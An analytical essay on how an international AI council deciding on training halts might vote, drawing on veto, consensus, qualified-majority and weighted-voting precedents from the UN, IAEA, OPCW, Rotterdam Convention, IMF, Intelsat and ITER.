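Permanent members of the UN Security Council have often used the veto to protect themselves, and the Council has never imposed sanctions on one. Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw from Egypt in October 1956, as they prepared to intervene there, and five days later the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its own intervention in Hungary. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment over Nicaragua. On 25 February 2022, 11 members voted for a resolution on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

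A veto can also protect its holder's allies. Russia has vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on many of them. The United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions critical of Israel, and in September 2025 it vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. On an AI council, A might use its veto to protect a friendly country that hosted its companies' data centres.

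Russia has also used its veto to shut down investigations. In 2017, it blocked the renewal of a joint UN team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, after the team had blamed the Syrian government. In March 2024, it ended the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea and were investigating suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Thirteen members voted to keep the experts and China abstained. A veto limited to findings would do less damage than one that also covered the inspectors' mandate and budget, because without inspectors the council might never have a report to vote on.

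Defenders of the veto reply that the Security Council was never meant to coerce its permanent members, because trying could start a world war. They can also point out that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union (later Russia) has left the UN in eighty years. This is consistent with Connally's warning but does not prove it, because great powers have other reasons to stay.

In April 2022, the General Assembly slightly increased the political pressure on states that cast vetoes. Resolution 76/262, led by Liechtenstein, requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto. The state that cast the veto may speak first, but it does not have to attend or explain itself, and the Assembly cannot overturn the veto. The first such debate took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea.

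The vetoes on the North Korea experts in 2024 and on Gaza in 2025 came after the new rule, so the prospect of a debate did not deter them. It may have deterred others, but there is little record of vetoes that governments decided not to cast. An AI council could easily adopt the same procedure and publish the inspectors' report before the debate, so that A would have to respond to specific test results.

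### Chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, comes closer to the planned division of work on an AI council. Experts assess a chemical against written criteria, and states then decide whether to list it. Listing does not ban the chemical, but it requires exporters to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it.

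The Rotterdam Convention's review committee of 31 government-appointed experts recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, which the World Health Organization classes as a carcinogen. In 2006 the conference of the parties agreed that chrysotile met the criteria, but did not list it because a listing requires consensus and Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru objected. Chrysotile has stayed on the agenda ever since, longer than any other chemical the committee has recommended.

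The countries opposing the listing have changed over time. In 2011, they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last mines stopped producing, but the remaining opponents were still enough to block a listing. At a later conference, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria blocked it, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*.

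Supporters of a listing have tried to change the rule. A group of African states proposed amending the article on how the parties change the treaty's annexes, but withdrew the proposal in 2019 (Rotterdam Convention, *Proposed amendments*). Switzerland, Australia and others then proposed a second list for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list, which parties could add to by a three-quarters vote. The change would apply only to states that ratified it, and only after three quarters of the parties had done so (Rotterdam Convention brochure, 2023).

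The proposal came to a vote in May 2023. The treaty allows voting on amendments to its main text, though not on listings, and Russia twice challenged the president's decision to proceed. She won the secret ballots on these challenges with 90 and then 95 of 141 votes. The amendment received 92 of 132 votes (70%), seven short of the required three quarters. *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental talks, records China's objection that voting on substantive matters subjects the minority to the majority and harms everyone. India observed that the 40 opponents represented more than half the world's population.

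At the latest conference, in May 2025, 33 countries and the European Union spoke in favour of listing chrysotile, among them Iran, which helped to block it in 2006. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025) name six opponents in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Belarus, India and Laos. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, nearly two decades after the conference agreed that it met the criteria. Other opponents cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda of its next meeting, due in 2027.

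Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item the parties had failed to settle after three conferences. Colombia, the EU and several others instead wanted a vote on any chemical that had failed three times, as Allan and colleagues reported. Kazakhstan later withdrew its proposal, and the conference again postponed a decision on the unresolved voting text in its rules of procedure. States that benefit from a consensus rule can use it to block changes to the rule, so the founders of an AI council could not count on correcting a bad voting rule later.

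In 2006, the opponents of chrysotile accepted the experts' conclusion but blocked the action that was supposed to follow. On an AI council where a finding automatically starts a halt, A could not accept the finding and still block the halt. To avoid the halt, it would have to dispute the test results, which would put pressure on the inspectors. Something similar has happened with newer chemicals. In 2025, the conference deferred eight of the ten it considered, and in five cases opponents denied that the chemical met the criteria, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

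The Wall Street Journal estimated the chrysotile asbestos trade at $600 million a year in 2005, and a listing would still have allowed that trade. Even with so little at stake, states blocked a listing for almost twenty years. A and B would have far more at stake in a finding on AI, and so far stronger reasons to block it.

### Consensus for everyone or a veto for two

Under the Rotterdam Convention, Laos has the same blocking power as Russia, the world's largest asbestos producer. The argument that a halt needs the frontier states' cooperation supports a veto only for states that could make the halt fail by refusing to take part. On the model council, those states are A and B, so the argument does not justify giving the other 13 members the same blocking power.

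Consensus would also make blocking less visible. A could ask a friendly government to object and so avoid casting the deciding vote against its own inspectors' evidence. If only A and B had vetoes, one of them would have to block the decision openly. But consensus treats all states alike, which governments without frontier developers may value. It also reflects the principle China defended in 2023, that a majority should not bind a minority. A two-state veto would protect only A and B from the majority, though the other states need less protection here because most of them would lose little from a halt.

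The effect of a finding that A rejects also depends on who else is on the council. According to MIRI's summary, most AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A council that included the Netherlands could pass a finding over A's objection and then restrict A's supply of new chips. A could keep using the chips it already had, but continued training could become more expensive. Some states without frontier developers therefore have a claim to be indispensable.

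Defenders of the veto also reply that states often hold a veto without using it. China is North Korea's main ally, yet it voted for every round of UN sanctions on the country between 2006 and 2017. The United States abstained in March 2024 and let a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza pass, after vetoing earlier ones. In the Rotterdam Convention, opponents of listing fenthion, a pesticide used against crop-eating birds, gave way in 2025 after ten years. Delegates suggested to Allan and colleagues that trade in fenthion might have stopped, or that help with alternatives might have changed the opponents' minds.

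These cases show that a veto need not mean permanent deadlock, but they give only limited reason to hope that A would let through a finding against itself. China and the United States let through decisions about their allies, and they could tolerate the consequences. Canada stopped defending asbestos once it had no working mines left to protect. A halt in AI is likely to cost more as the industry grows, so waiting may make A less willing to accept one.

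A does have one reason to give way that the asbestos exporters lacked. Much of the harm from exported asbestos falls on workers in other countries, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm A's own population first. A's government might therefore let a finding pass if it trusted the tests and believed that B would stop too.

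## The case for a majority or qualified majority of states

Supporters of majority voting argue that a dangerous system built in A threatens all 15 members, so all 15 should have a say in whether training continues. If A and B have vetoes, the two members that profit most from training decide how much risk the other 13 must face. Supporters also do not want a finding to depend on whether A's government trusts the tests or believes that B would stop too. Under a majority rule, A and B have one vote each and must persuade other governments to win.

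Defenders of the veto often appeal to sovereignty, the principle that no one may bind a state without its consent. This principle can also support majority voting, because other states have not consented to the danger that one state's AI training poses to them.

### Who bears the cost and who bears the danger

Suppose, for illustration, that a halt costs A and B 100 units each and the other 13 members 5 each, or 265 in total, and that continued training would do expected harm *h* to each of the 15 members. The halt is worth its total cost if 15*h* is more than 265, or *h* is above about 18. If each government votes in its own interest, the 13 non-frontier members support a halt once *h* is above 5, and A and B only once it is above 100.

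| Expected harm to each member (*h*) | Is a halt worth its total cost? | Result under majority voting | Result if A and B have vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | No | Training continues | Training continues |
| 5 to 18 | No | Halt | Training continues |
| 18 to 100 | Yes | Halt | Training continues |
| Above 100 | Yes | Halt | Halt |

When *h* is between 5 and 18, majority voting leads to halts that cost more than they are worth, because the members that vote for them bear little of the cost. When *h* is between 18 and 100, A and B use their vetoes to block worthwhile halts, because they consider only the harm to themselves. Different costs would change these ranges, but both mistakes can occur whenever the danger is the same for every member and a halt costs A and B more than it costs each of the others.

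A two-thirds rule would not protect A and B in this example, because the other 13 members all want the same thing. It would help them only if those members disagreed, perhaps because some host A's data centres or doubt the test results.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. Vetoes for A and B violate the first condition, and a two-thirds rule violates the second because it favours continued training. Supporters of a two-thirds rule therefore need to justify that preference, and they usually argue that halting an industry on weak evidence would be expensive. They can add that a finding backed by ten states is harder to dismiss than one backed by eight.

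### The 15-member council in the book's draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out a detailed majority rule. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who are connected to the two-member design. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency and ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Its parties would recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere on earth "would be a threat to all Parties", which is the premise of the case for majority voting.

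Article III of the draft gives the agency an Executive Council of 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no vetoes, so the United States and China would always hold two of the 15 votes, like A and B on the model council. The other ten members serve two-year terms, with seats distributed by region.

| Decision | Support needed |
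|---|---|
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council |
| Ruling that a state has violated the treaty | Majority of the council |
| Making an emergency change to the compute limits last beyond 30 days | Majority of the council |
| Exempting an activity, such as medical AI, from the limits | Two thirds of the council |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two thirds of the council |
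| Changing the voting rules | Every party to the treaty |

A majority means eight votes if all 15 members vote, and possibly fewer if some are absent, since the quorum is ten. Members must spend 24 hours seeking consensus before they vote on the agency's proposed changes. The draft makes it easier to tighten the limits than to grant exceptions.

The provision closest to a finding is Article IV, which lets the agency pause a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The article does not specify which part of the agency would give the order. If the council did, eight votes would be enough, even if the United States and China both opposed it. In Scher and colleagues' later draft, either country could veto the same order.

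Eight governments could also do much more than pause a run. After ruling that A had violated the treaty, they could require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber operations and military strikes on data centres. A government that expected to be in the minority would be reluctant to sign such a treaty, although it could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Once the treaty was in force, the amendment rule would protect majority voting, because A could not gain a veto unless every other party agreed.

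Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published the two-member design two months later. They open with the book's argument and thank Soares for his comments, and many of their articles use nearly the same wording as the earlier version. Their commentary on the council does not mention the 15-member version, so it gives no direct reason for the change, but its general arguments for a small council that both countries can accept may explain it. All parties would have funded the first agency, on a scale derived from UN contributions, whereas only Executive Council members would fund the second.

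### How the IAEA board votes on non-compliance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the best test of majority voting on a disputed technical question. Its inspectors check, under safeguards agreements, that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they report a breach, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether the state is in non-compliance. The agency's statute gives each member one vote. Approving the budget requires two thirds of those present and voting, but a finding of non-compliance requires only a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes.

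The statute also requires the board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the board has sometimes made the finding first and reported it after a separate vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Share of votes cast | Share of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, finding (September 2005) | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 96% | 63% |
| Iran, report to the Security Council (February 2006) | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 77% |
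| Syria, finding and report (June 2011) | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 74% | 49% |
| Iran, finding (June 2025) | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 86% | 54% |
| Iran, report to the Security Council (September 2026) | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 88% | 66% |

An Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA board then passed seven resolutions on Iran before an eighth declared it non-compliant, just over three years after the revelation. That resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), cites the earlier seven. Only Venezuela voted against it, while Russia and China abstained. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* noted at the time that the resolution left open when the case would go to the UN Security Council.

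Russia and China voted with the majority in February 2006, when the IAEA board sent Iran's case to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council lifted those sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they returned in 2025.

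Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, Syria, in September 2007, and in early 2008 the United States said that the building had been a secret reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The IAEA board made its finding against Syria in June 2011, three years and nine months after the bombing. Diplomats told Space Daily that 17 members voted in favour (*IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations*), which was less than half of the board. Russia and China were among the six members that voted against, so the Security Council took no action.

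The IAEA board's second finding against Iran, in 2025, concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. The investigation had begun in 2018, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, so the finding took about seven years. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to The Independent's *UN nuclear watchdog's board of governors finds Iran isn't complying*. Iran immediately announced a new enrichment facility, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

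Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. After another critical resolution in November 2025, it cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The war makes it hard to tell how much of this the votes alone would have caused. The board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council until September 2026, and Russia and China are likely to block any action there.

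### What the nuclear votes suggest for an AI council

In all five resolutions, at least two thirds of the members that voted yes or no voted yes. Only the February 2006 resolution reached the 24 votes needed for two thirds of the whole board. In these cases, how abstentions were counted would therefore have mattered more than whether the rule required a simple majority or two thirds.

If the model council split roughly as the board did on Syria, seven members would support a finding, three would oppose it and five would abstain. The finding would pass if the treaty required a simple majority or two thirds of votes cast, because seven out of ten is 70%. It would fail if the treaty required a majority of all 15 members, which is eight votes, or two thirds of them, which is ten. When the required majority is based on all members, an abstention has the same effect as a no. A could then block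 a finding by persuading friendly governments to abstain, which is easier than persuading them to vote against the inspectors.

The five votes also offer a possible reason to prefer the stricter count. Only the resolution with 27 supporters led to new Security Council action, because Russia and China supported it. A threshold of 24 would have prevented the findings that had little effect at the Security Council, but it would also have blocked the September 2005 finding, on which the later action depended.

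The board was slow to act even though its rules allow majority votes. Some of the delay came from investigations and talks with Iran, and some from the board's habit of seeking consensus. The board broke with that habit in its September 2005 resolution, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Iran has used the lack of consensus to attack such findings ever since. Its foreign ministry blamed the 2005 vote on pressure from "certain powers", and in 2026 its mission complained that the board had again acted "nonconsensually", as The Straits Times reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. An AI council would have to act much faster, since a training run may last only a few months.

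The Syrian case is also a warning about how politicians read technical reports. Mark Hibbs wrote in *The IAEA and Syria* (2011) that the agency's safeguards experts were virtually certain the building was a reactor, but its lawyers changed the wording to "very likely". Governments critical of the resolution then argued that "very likely" was too weak for a finding. Hibbs thought many abstainers no longer trusted the inspectors, and that other political concerns had influenced their votes. Votes in favour can have political motives too. According to Nuclear Engineering International, observers linked India's unexpected yes vote in 2005 to its new relationship with the United States.

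Part of the trouble was that the board had never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Hibbs suggested that an expert panel could write a definition, which might leave less room for politics. But he warned that a strict definition could show states how to cheat and could keep the board from acting in an unusual case. Drafters of a capability trigger would face the same choice. A trigger that names an exact test score is harder to dispute but easier for developers to train around, and a new danger might not affect the score.

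None of these votes went against a state as powerful as A. The five permanent members of the Security Council accept safeguards only voluntarily and on selected civilian sites, and the board has never found any of them in non-compliance. The votes therefore show that a majority can outvote Russia and China when they defend another state, but not what would happen if the majority ordered one of them to close its own facilities.

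### The chemical weapons votes of 2018 and 2021

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have used a qualified majority in a similar dispute. When its conference of all member states cannot reach consensus on a substantive matter, a decision requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. As in Vienna, abstentions do not count.

After Russia's 2017 veto ended the joint UN investigation in Syria, Britain and other governments proposed at a special session of the OPCW conference in June 2018 that the organisation's own staff investigate instead. The conference agreed by 82 votes to 24, 11 more than the 71 needed. Russia, which had no veto at the conference, voted no and argued that the decision went beyond the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's powers.

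The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The decision needed the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28, and received 29. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The votes in favour were 85% of those cast, but they would have been 64%, short of two thirds, if abstentions had counted.

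The 2018 decision is the stronger precedent for an AI council, because a qualified majority in one body restarted an investigation that a great power had blocked in another. If A vetoed an inspection under another agreement, a council with a two-thirds rule might still be able to send inspectors or publish their evidence.

Both decisions mainly concerned the duties of the OPCW's staff and the rights of its members, which the organisation controlled, so the conference could carry them out without Syria's help. It could not make the Syrian government give up its weapons, and inspectors gained much better access only after that government fell in December 2024. A halt needs the cooperation of the examined state, so it is more like the demand that Syria ignored than like these two decisions.

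### Double majorities in the EU and the Montreal Protocol

A double majority requires a decision to pass two counts. The Council of the European Union balances large and small states by requiring support from 55% of its members (15 of 27) who together represent 65% of the population. The 15 smallest members have only about a seventh of the population, so they cannot outvote the rest. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against the proposal.

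The population condition could give the largest states too much power. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people and could otherwise block any proposal. The EU treaties therefore require a blocking minority to include at least four states. If only three oppose a proposal, it passes even if the states supporting it have less than 65% of the EU's population.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most chemicals that damage the ozone layer, resembles a halt more closely because it restricts an industry. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by the treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, as long as the supporters include a majority of both the developing countries and the other parties. The stricter limits bind every party, including those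 that voted no. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The protocol's second condition was originally that the two-thirds majority represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest consumers great power to block decisions. The parties replaced this requirement with the two country groups in 1990, when they were trying to persuade more developing countries to join.

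The United States and China both belong to the Montreal Protocol, so each has accepted that a qualified majority could impose stricter limits on its industry. This weakens the claim that neither would join a body that could outvote it. But the parties have always tightened the limits by consensus, and no government has had to obey a decision it opposed. Producers also had substitutes for many of the chemicals, whereas a halt in AI is meant to stop developers from building the more capable systems they want.

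### A required majority among frontier states

A compromise based on the Montreal rule would give frontier states A and B each a veto in the model council. A finding would require ten votes overall and a majority within each of two groups, the frontier states and the other 13 members. Since A and B are the only frontier states, a majority of their group requires both. The condition for the other group would make no difference, because a finding with ten votes that included A and B would already have at least eight of the other 13. The council's power to act would fall from 15.1% under the plain two-thirds rule to 7.3%.

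The result depends heavily on how many states belong to the frontier group:

| Frontier states | Votes needed for a majority of the group | Votes that can block a finding within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

With a third frontier state, no member of the group could block a finding alone, and the 15-member council's power to act would rise to 12.1%. With a fourth, blocking would still take two votes, which could help A if the new state were an ally.

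The treaty could instead require the support of at least half of the frontier states. If there were two, A and B, the support of either would be enough, and the power to act would be 13.9%. If inspectors reported on a system built in A and A voted no, the finding would need B's support. A might accuse B of trying to hold back a rival, but B's vote would be more convincing because its own developers would also have to stop. However, A and B could still block every finding by agreeing to oppose them all.

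The rule could also borrow the EU's limit on small blocking minorities. A finding would normally need ten votes, including those of A and B, but 12 votes would be enough even if A, B or both voted against it. A would then need three other members to block a finding, and A and B together would need two others. The power to act would rise only from 7.3% to 7.9%, because 12 votes are rare when every member votes by coin toss. The change would matter much more after a convincing inspection report, when nearly all the other governments might vote the same way.

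The treaty would also have to define the frontier group. Instead of naming A and B, it could use a measure such as the amount of computing power in each country. Membership could then change as the technology spread, but governments would have a reason to influence who qualified. A could help an ally build enough data centres to join, and in a group of three their two votes could block any finding.

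## The case for weighted votes

If a treaty defines a frontier group, a state that barely qualifies may gain a veto while a state with slightly fewer data centres gets an ordinary vote. Weighted voting lets influence vary by degree. If a country's votes rose and fell with its computing capacity, for example, nobody would have to decide which countries count as frontier states.

Supporters see weighted votes as a way to persuade powerful states to join without giving each a veto. The treaty can give B enough votes that it is rarely outvoted, but not enough to block a finding alone. Weights can also reflect how much each state has at stake. In the earlier example, A lost 100 units from a halt and a non-frontier member lost 5, yet each had one vote under majority voting.

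Forethought reports some support for this view from the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who found in 1980 that the most efficient economic organisations used weighted votes and reached consensus most often. He attributed this to narrow tasks that threatened no individual member, objective criteria for decisions, and capable staff. An AI council might have capable staff, but a finding that a threshold had been crossed would directly threaten the state being examined, and governments could dispute the evidence for it.

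### Votes and power

Suppose member A has 45 votes, B has 25, and the other 13 members share 30 equally, or about 2.3 each. The quota is the share of all votes that a finding needs. At a quota of 70%, A can block a finding alone because everyone else has only 55 votes. B can block one alone only if the quota is above 75%, because the other members have 75 votes.

The last three columns below show shares of power, which are Banzhaf indices rescaled to add up to 100%.

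| Quota | Members that can block alone | A (45 votes) | B (25 votes) | Other 13 (30 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | None | 89.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 65% | A | 40.7% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| 70% | A | 48.0% | 47.0% | 5.0% |
| 76% | A and B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| 85% | A and B | 20.3% | 20.3% | 59.4% |

The 65% quota is the only one of these that gives members power roughly in proportion to their votes. With a simple majority, A can pass a finding with any three non-frontier members. It therefore rarely needs B, which has hardly more power than a non-frontier member despite having almost 11 times as many votes. At 70%, A and B have exactly enough votes to pass a finding by themselves. The other 13 members matter only when A wants a finding that B opposes, and A then needs at least 11 of them. At 85%, a finding needs A, B and seven others, as it does under the nine-vote rule with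 two vetoes.

Whether a member has an absolute veto under weighted voting therefore depends on the quota. At 65% or 70%, A has a veto but B does not. A would lose its veto only at 55% or below, and even under a simple majority, its opponents would need B and 11 of the other 13 members to outvote it.

### The 85% rule at the IMF

The United States has 16.5% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. This lets it veto decisions that need 85% of the votes, including amendments to the founding agreement and changes to members' financial shares, which largely determine their votes. It cannot block decisions that need 70% on its own. At the World Bank's main lending arm, where amendments also need 85%, the United States has 16.05% of the votes, according to the World Bank's *United States* page.

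*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports Leech's finding that American power at the IMF is much greater than the country's share of the votes, but falls steeply as the required majority rises. The United States nevertheless seems to value a secure veto more than the power to get things passed. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has let its voting share fall to make room for new members, while protecting its veto over major decisions.

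The 85% rule also makes voting shares hard to change. China's share of the world economy grew from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only about 6% of IMF votes. Boston University researchers calculated that applying the Fund's current formula in full would raise China to 13.84% and cut the United States to 13.99%, just below the 15% it needs to block decisions. But changing the formula also takes 85%, according to Boston University (2025), so the United States can block a change that would end its veto. The latest proposed increase in the Fund's resources would not change the American voting share, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

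The Congressional Research Service reports that China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank partly because it was frustrated with its share. China has 26.4% of the votes there, and the United States has not joined. If an AI council's weights lagged behind the industry in the same way, a rising state might set up a rival body, leaving two councils with incomplete membership. The treaty could avoid this by requiring the weights to be recalculated every year without a vote.

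### Intelsat's interim rule

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, began in 1964 with rules that kept the United States in charge but gave its allies some influence. Under its founding agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published in the UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member's votes equalled its percentage share of the costs. The United States had 61 votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

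Members had to seek unanimity first. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast settled ordinary matters, so the United States could win these alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets and contracts, the supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which in practice meant the United States plus allies with 12.5 votes. After 60 days without a decision, 8.5 extra votes were enough for some of these matters, such as particular contracts and satellite launches.

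The European members had 30.5 votes between them. If they all opposed the United States, its only possible allies were Canada, Australia and Japan, which together had exactly 8.5. A united Europe could therefore delay a decision for 60 days, but could not block it permanently if those three sided with the United States. Such splits were rare because members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

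In the model council, a similar rule would let A pass a finding against B's system with the support of six non-frontier members, or four after 60 days. A finding against A's system would be much harder to pass. It would need 57.5 votes at first, and the other members together have only 55. After 60 days the requirement would fall to 53.5, and the finding could pass only if B and all 13 others supported it.

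The United States accepted these rules as temporary. Its negotiators expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and they promised to renegotiate in return for control in the early years. Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. Like Intelsat, an AI treaty could set an expiry date for its first weights, so that a state could not keep an outdated share by blocking reform.

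### Contribution-based votes at ITER

The United States and China already belong to a body with weighted votes, ITER, in which each has less than 10% of the votes. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in France. Europe contributes 45.6%, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States contribute 9.1% each. Votes reflect these contributions under the founding treaty, *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006).

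ITER's weights matter less than they first appear to. Twelve kinds of decision require unanimity, including the total budget, the choice of director, new members and proposed amendments, as does the weighted voting system itself. On other matters, members must try to reach consensus before they vote by weight. The founders of an AI council modeled on ITER would probably require unanimity for findings too, since a halt would matter more to A than the choice of a director.

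Decisions on public health, safety and licensing at ITER also need the agreement of the host, the European Atomic Energy Community. A country might claim a similar right over data centres on its territory. However, people near a reactor bear much of the danger from an accident, whereas the danger from an AI system is not local.

### Intelsat as a model for an AGI project

Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. It argued that the United States would accept weighted votes because they preserve its control, while special majorities would give allies real influence. The United States also depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites because of the chip supply chain, so allies could bargain for better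 terms.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a more detailed plan that ties votes to investment. The United States would have 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members would share 15%. Later investors and countries that respect the project's limits would hold the rest. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

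These rules suit a project whose members pay for something they all want to build. A government that invests half the money has a good claim to half the say in how to spend it. Members of a council making findings share no such goal, because some want to keep training the systems under review and others want to stop. The largest member's votes at Intelsat helped to get satellites launched, but A would mostly use its votes on the AI council to prevent a halt. Many of the people most affected by A's decision would have invested nothing.

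The AGI plan does not use a weighted vote for the decision that most resembles a finding. If members disagreed about whether the project had reached AGI, an expert committee would decide. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, as protection against an American takeover. If each leader could use the switches alone, a founder with about 2% of the votes could stop training that the majority wanted to continue.

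### Which criterion favours whom

Intelsat's founders based the first shares on international telephone traffic, the satellites' main intended use. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Governments choosing a criterion for weighting votes on AI would likewise know in advance whom it helped.

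In the table below, a finding needs two thirds of the votes. The computing shares are invented. The contributions follow the shares of the regular UN budget that the United States (A) and China (B) pay, and the population figures follow their shares of world population.

| Criterion | A | B | Other 13 together | Can A block alone? | Can A and B block together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 60% | 20% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
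| Contributions | 22% | 20% | 58% | No | Yes |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% | No | No |
| Exposure to harm, if equal for every state | 6.7% | 6.7% | 86.7% | No | No |

Computing capacity is the easiest of these measures to defend, since a halt depends most on the states that would have to switch machines off. But it gives the most votes to the states with the most to lose from a halt. It would also reward governments for building more data centres, which could speed up the race the treaty is supposed to control.

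Weighting by contributions also favours rich states, though less heavily, and gives them a reason to fund inspections. A wealthy government could keep raising its payments to gain votes unless the treaty set a cap, as Intelsat's permanent rules did. Weighting by population favours China and India, which have about 35% of the world's people between them and could together block a finding. The United States would have little reason to accept a 4% share of the votes.

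Weighting votes by exposure to harm would give the most votes to the states that now have the least control over the danger, but nobody knows how to measure exposure. If every person faces the same risk, this amounts to weighting by population. A state with weak hospitals might claim extra votes because an engineered disease would kill more of its people, and State A could reply that its own citizens live closest to the AI systems.

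Combining several criteria would not end disputes over the weights. The IMF's formula includes an economy's size, openness, variability of trade and capital flows, and reserves. Boston University researchers object that the formula's measure of openness counts some cross-border flows twice, which favours advanced economies.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose, who devised the Banzhaf index before Banzhaf did, wanted every citizen to have the same influence on an international decision, whatever the size of their country. In his model, citizens first vote within each country, and the country's delegate then casts all its votes for the winning side. One citizen decides the national result only if the others split evenly. If *N* citizens vote independently by coin toss, the chance of this is approximately:

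√(2 / (π*N*))

This is about 1 in 1,250 for a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for one with 100 million. The larger country has 100 times as many voters, but each is only ten times less likely to decide the result, so its delegate needs ten times the power of the other's. In general, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains, each country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

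Giving countries votes in that proportion does not guarantee them power in that proportion, for the same reason that B's 25 votes could give it either 1% or 47% of the power. The quota also has to be right. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) puts the best quota at about 62% for a European Union of 25 members and 61.5% for one of 27.

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so under Penrose's rule it would have about twice as many votes. A country with 3.5 million people would have a tenth as many votes as the United States, instead of the hundredth it would have if votes were proportional to population. The rule helps small countries and narrows the gap between the two frontier states, but it gives neither of those states extra votes to reflect what it would lose from a halt.

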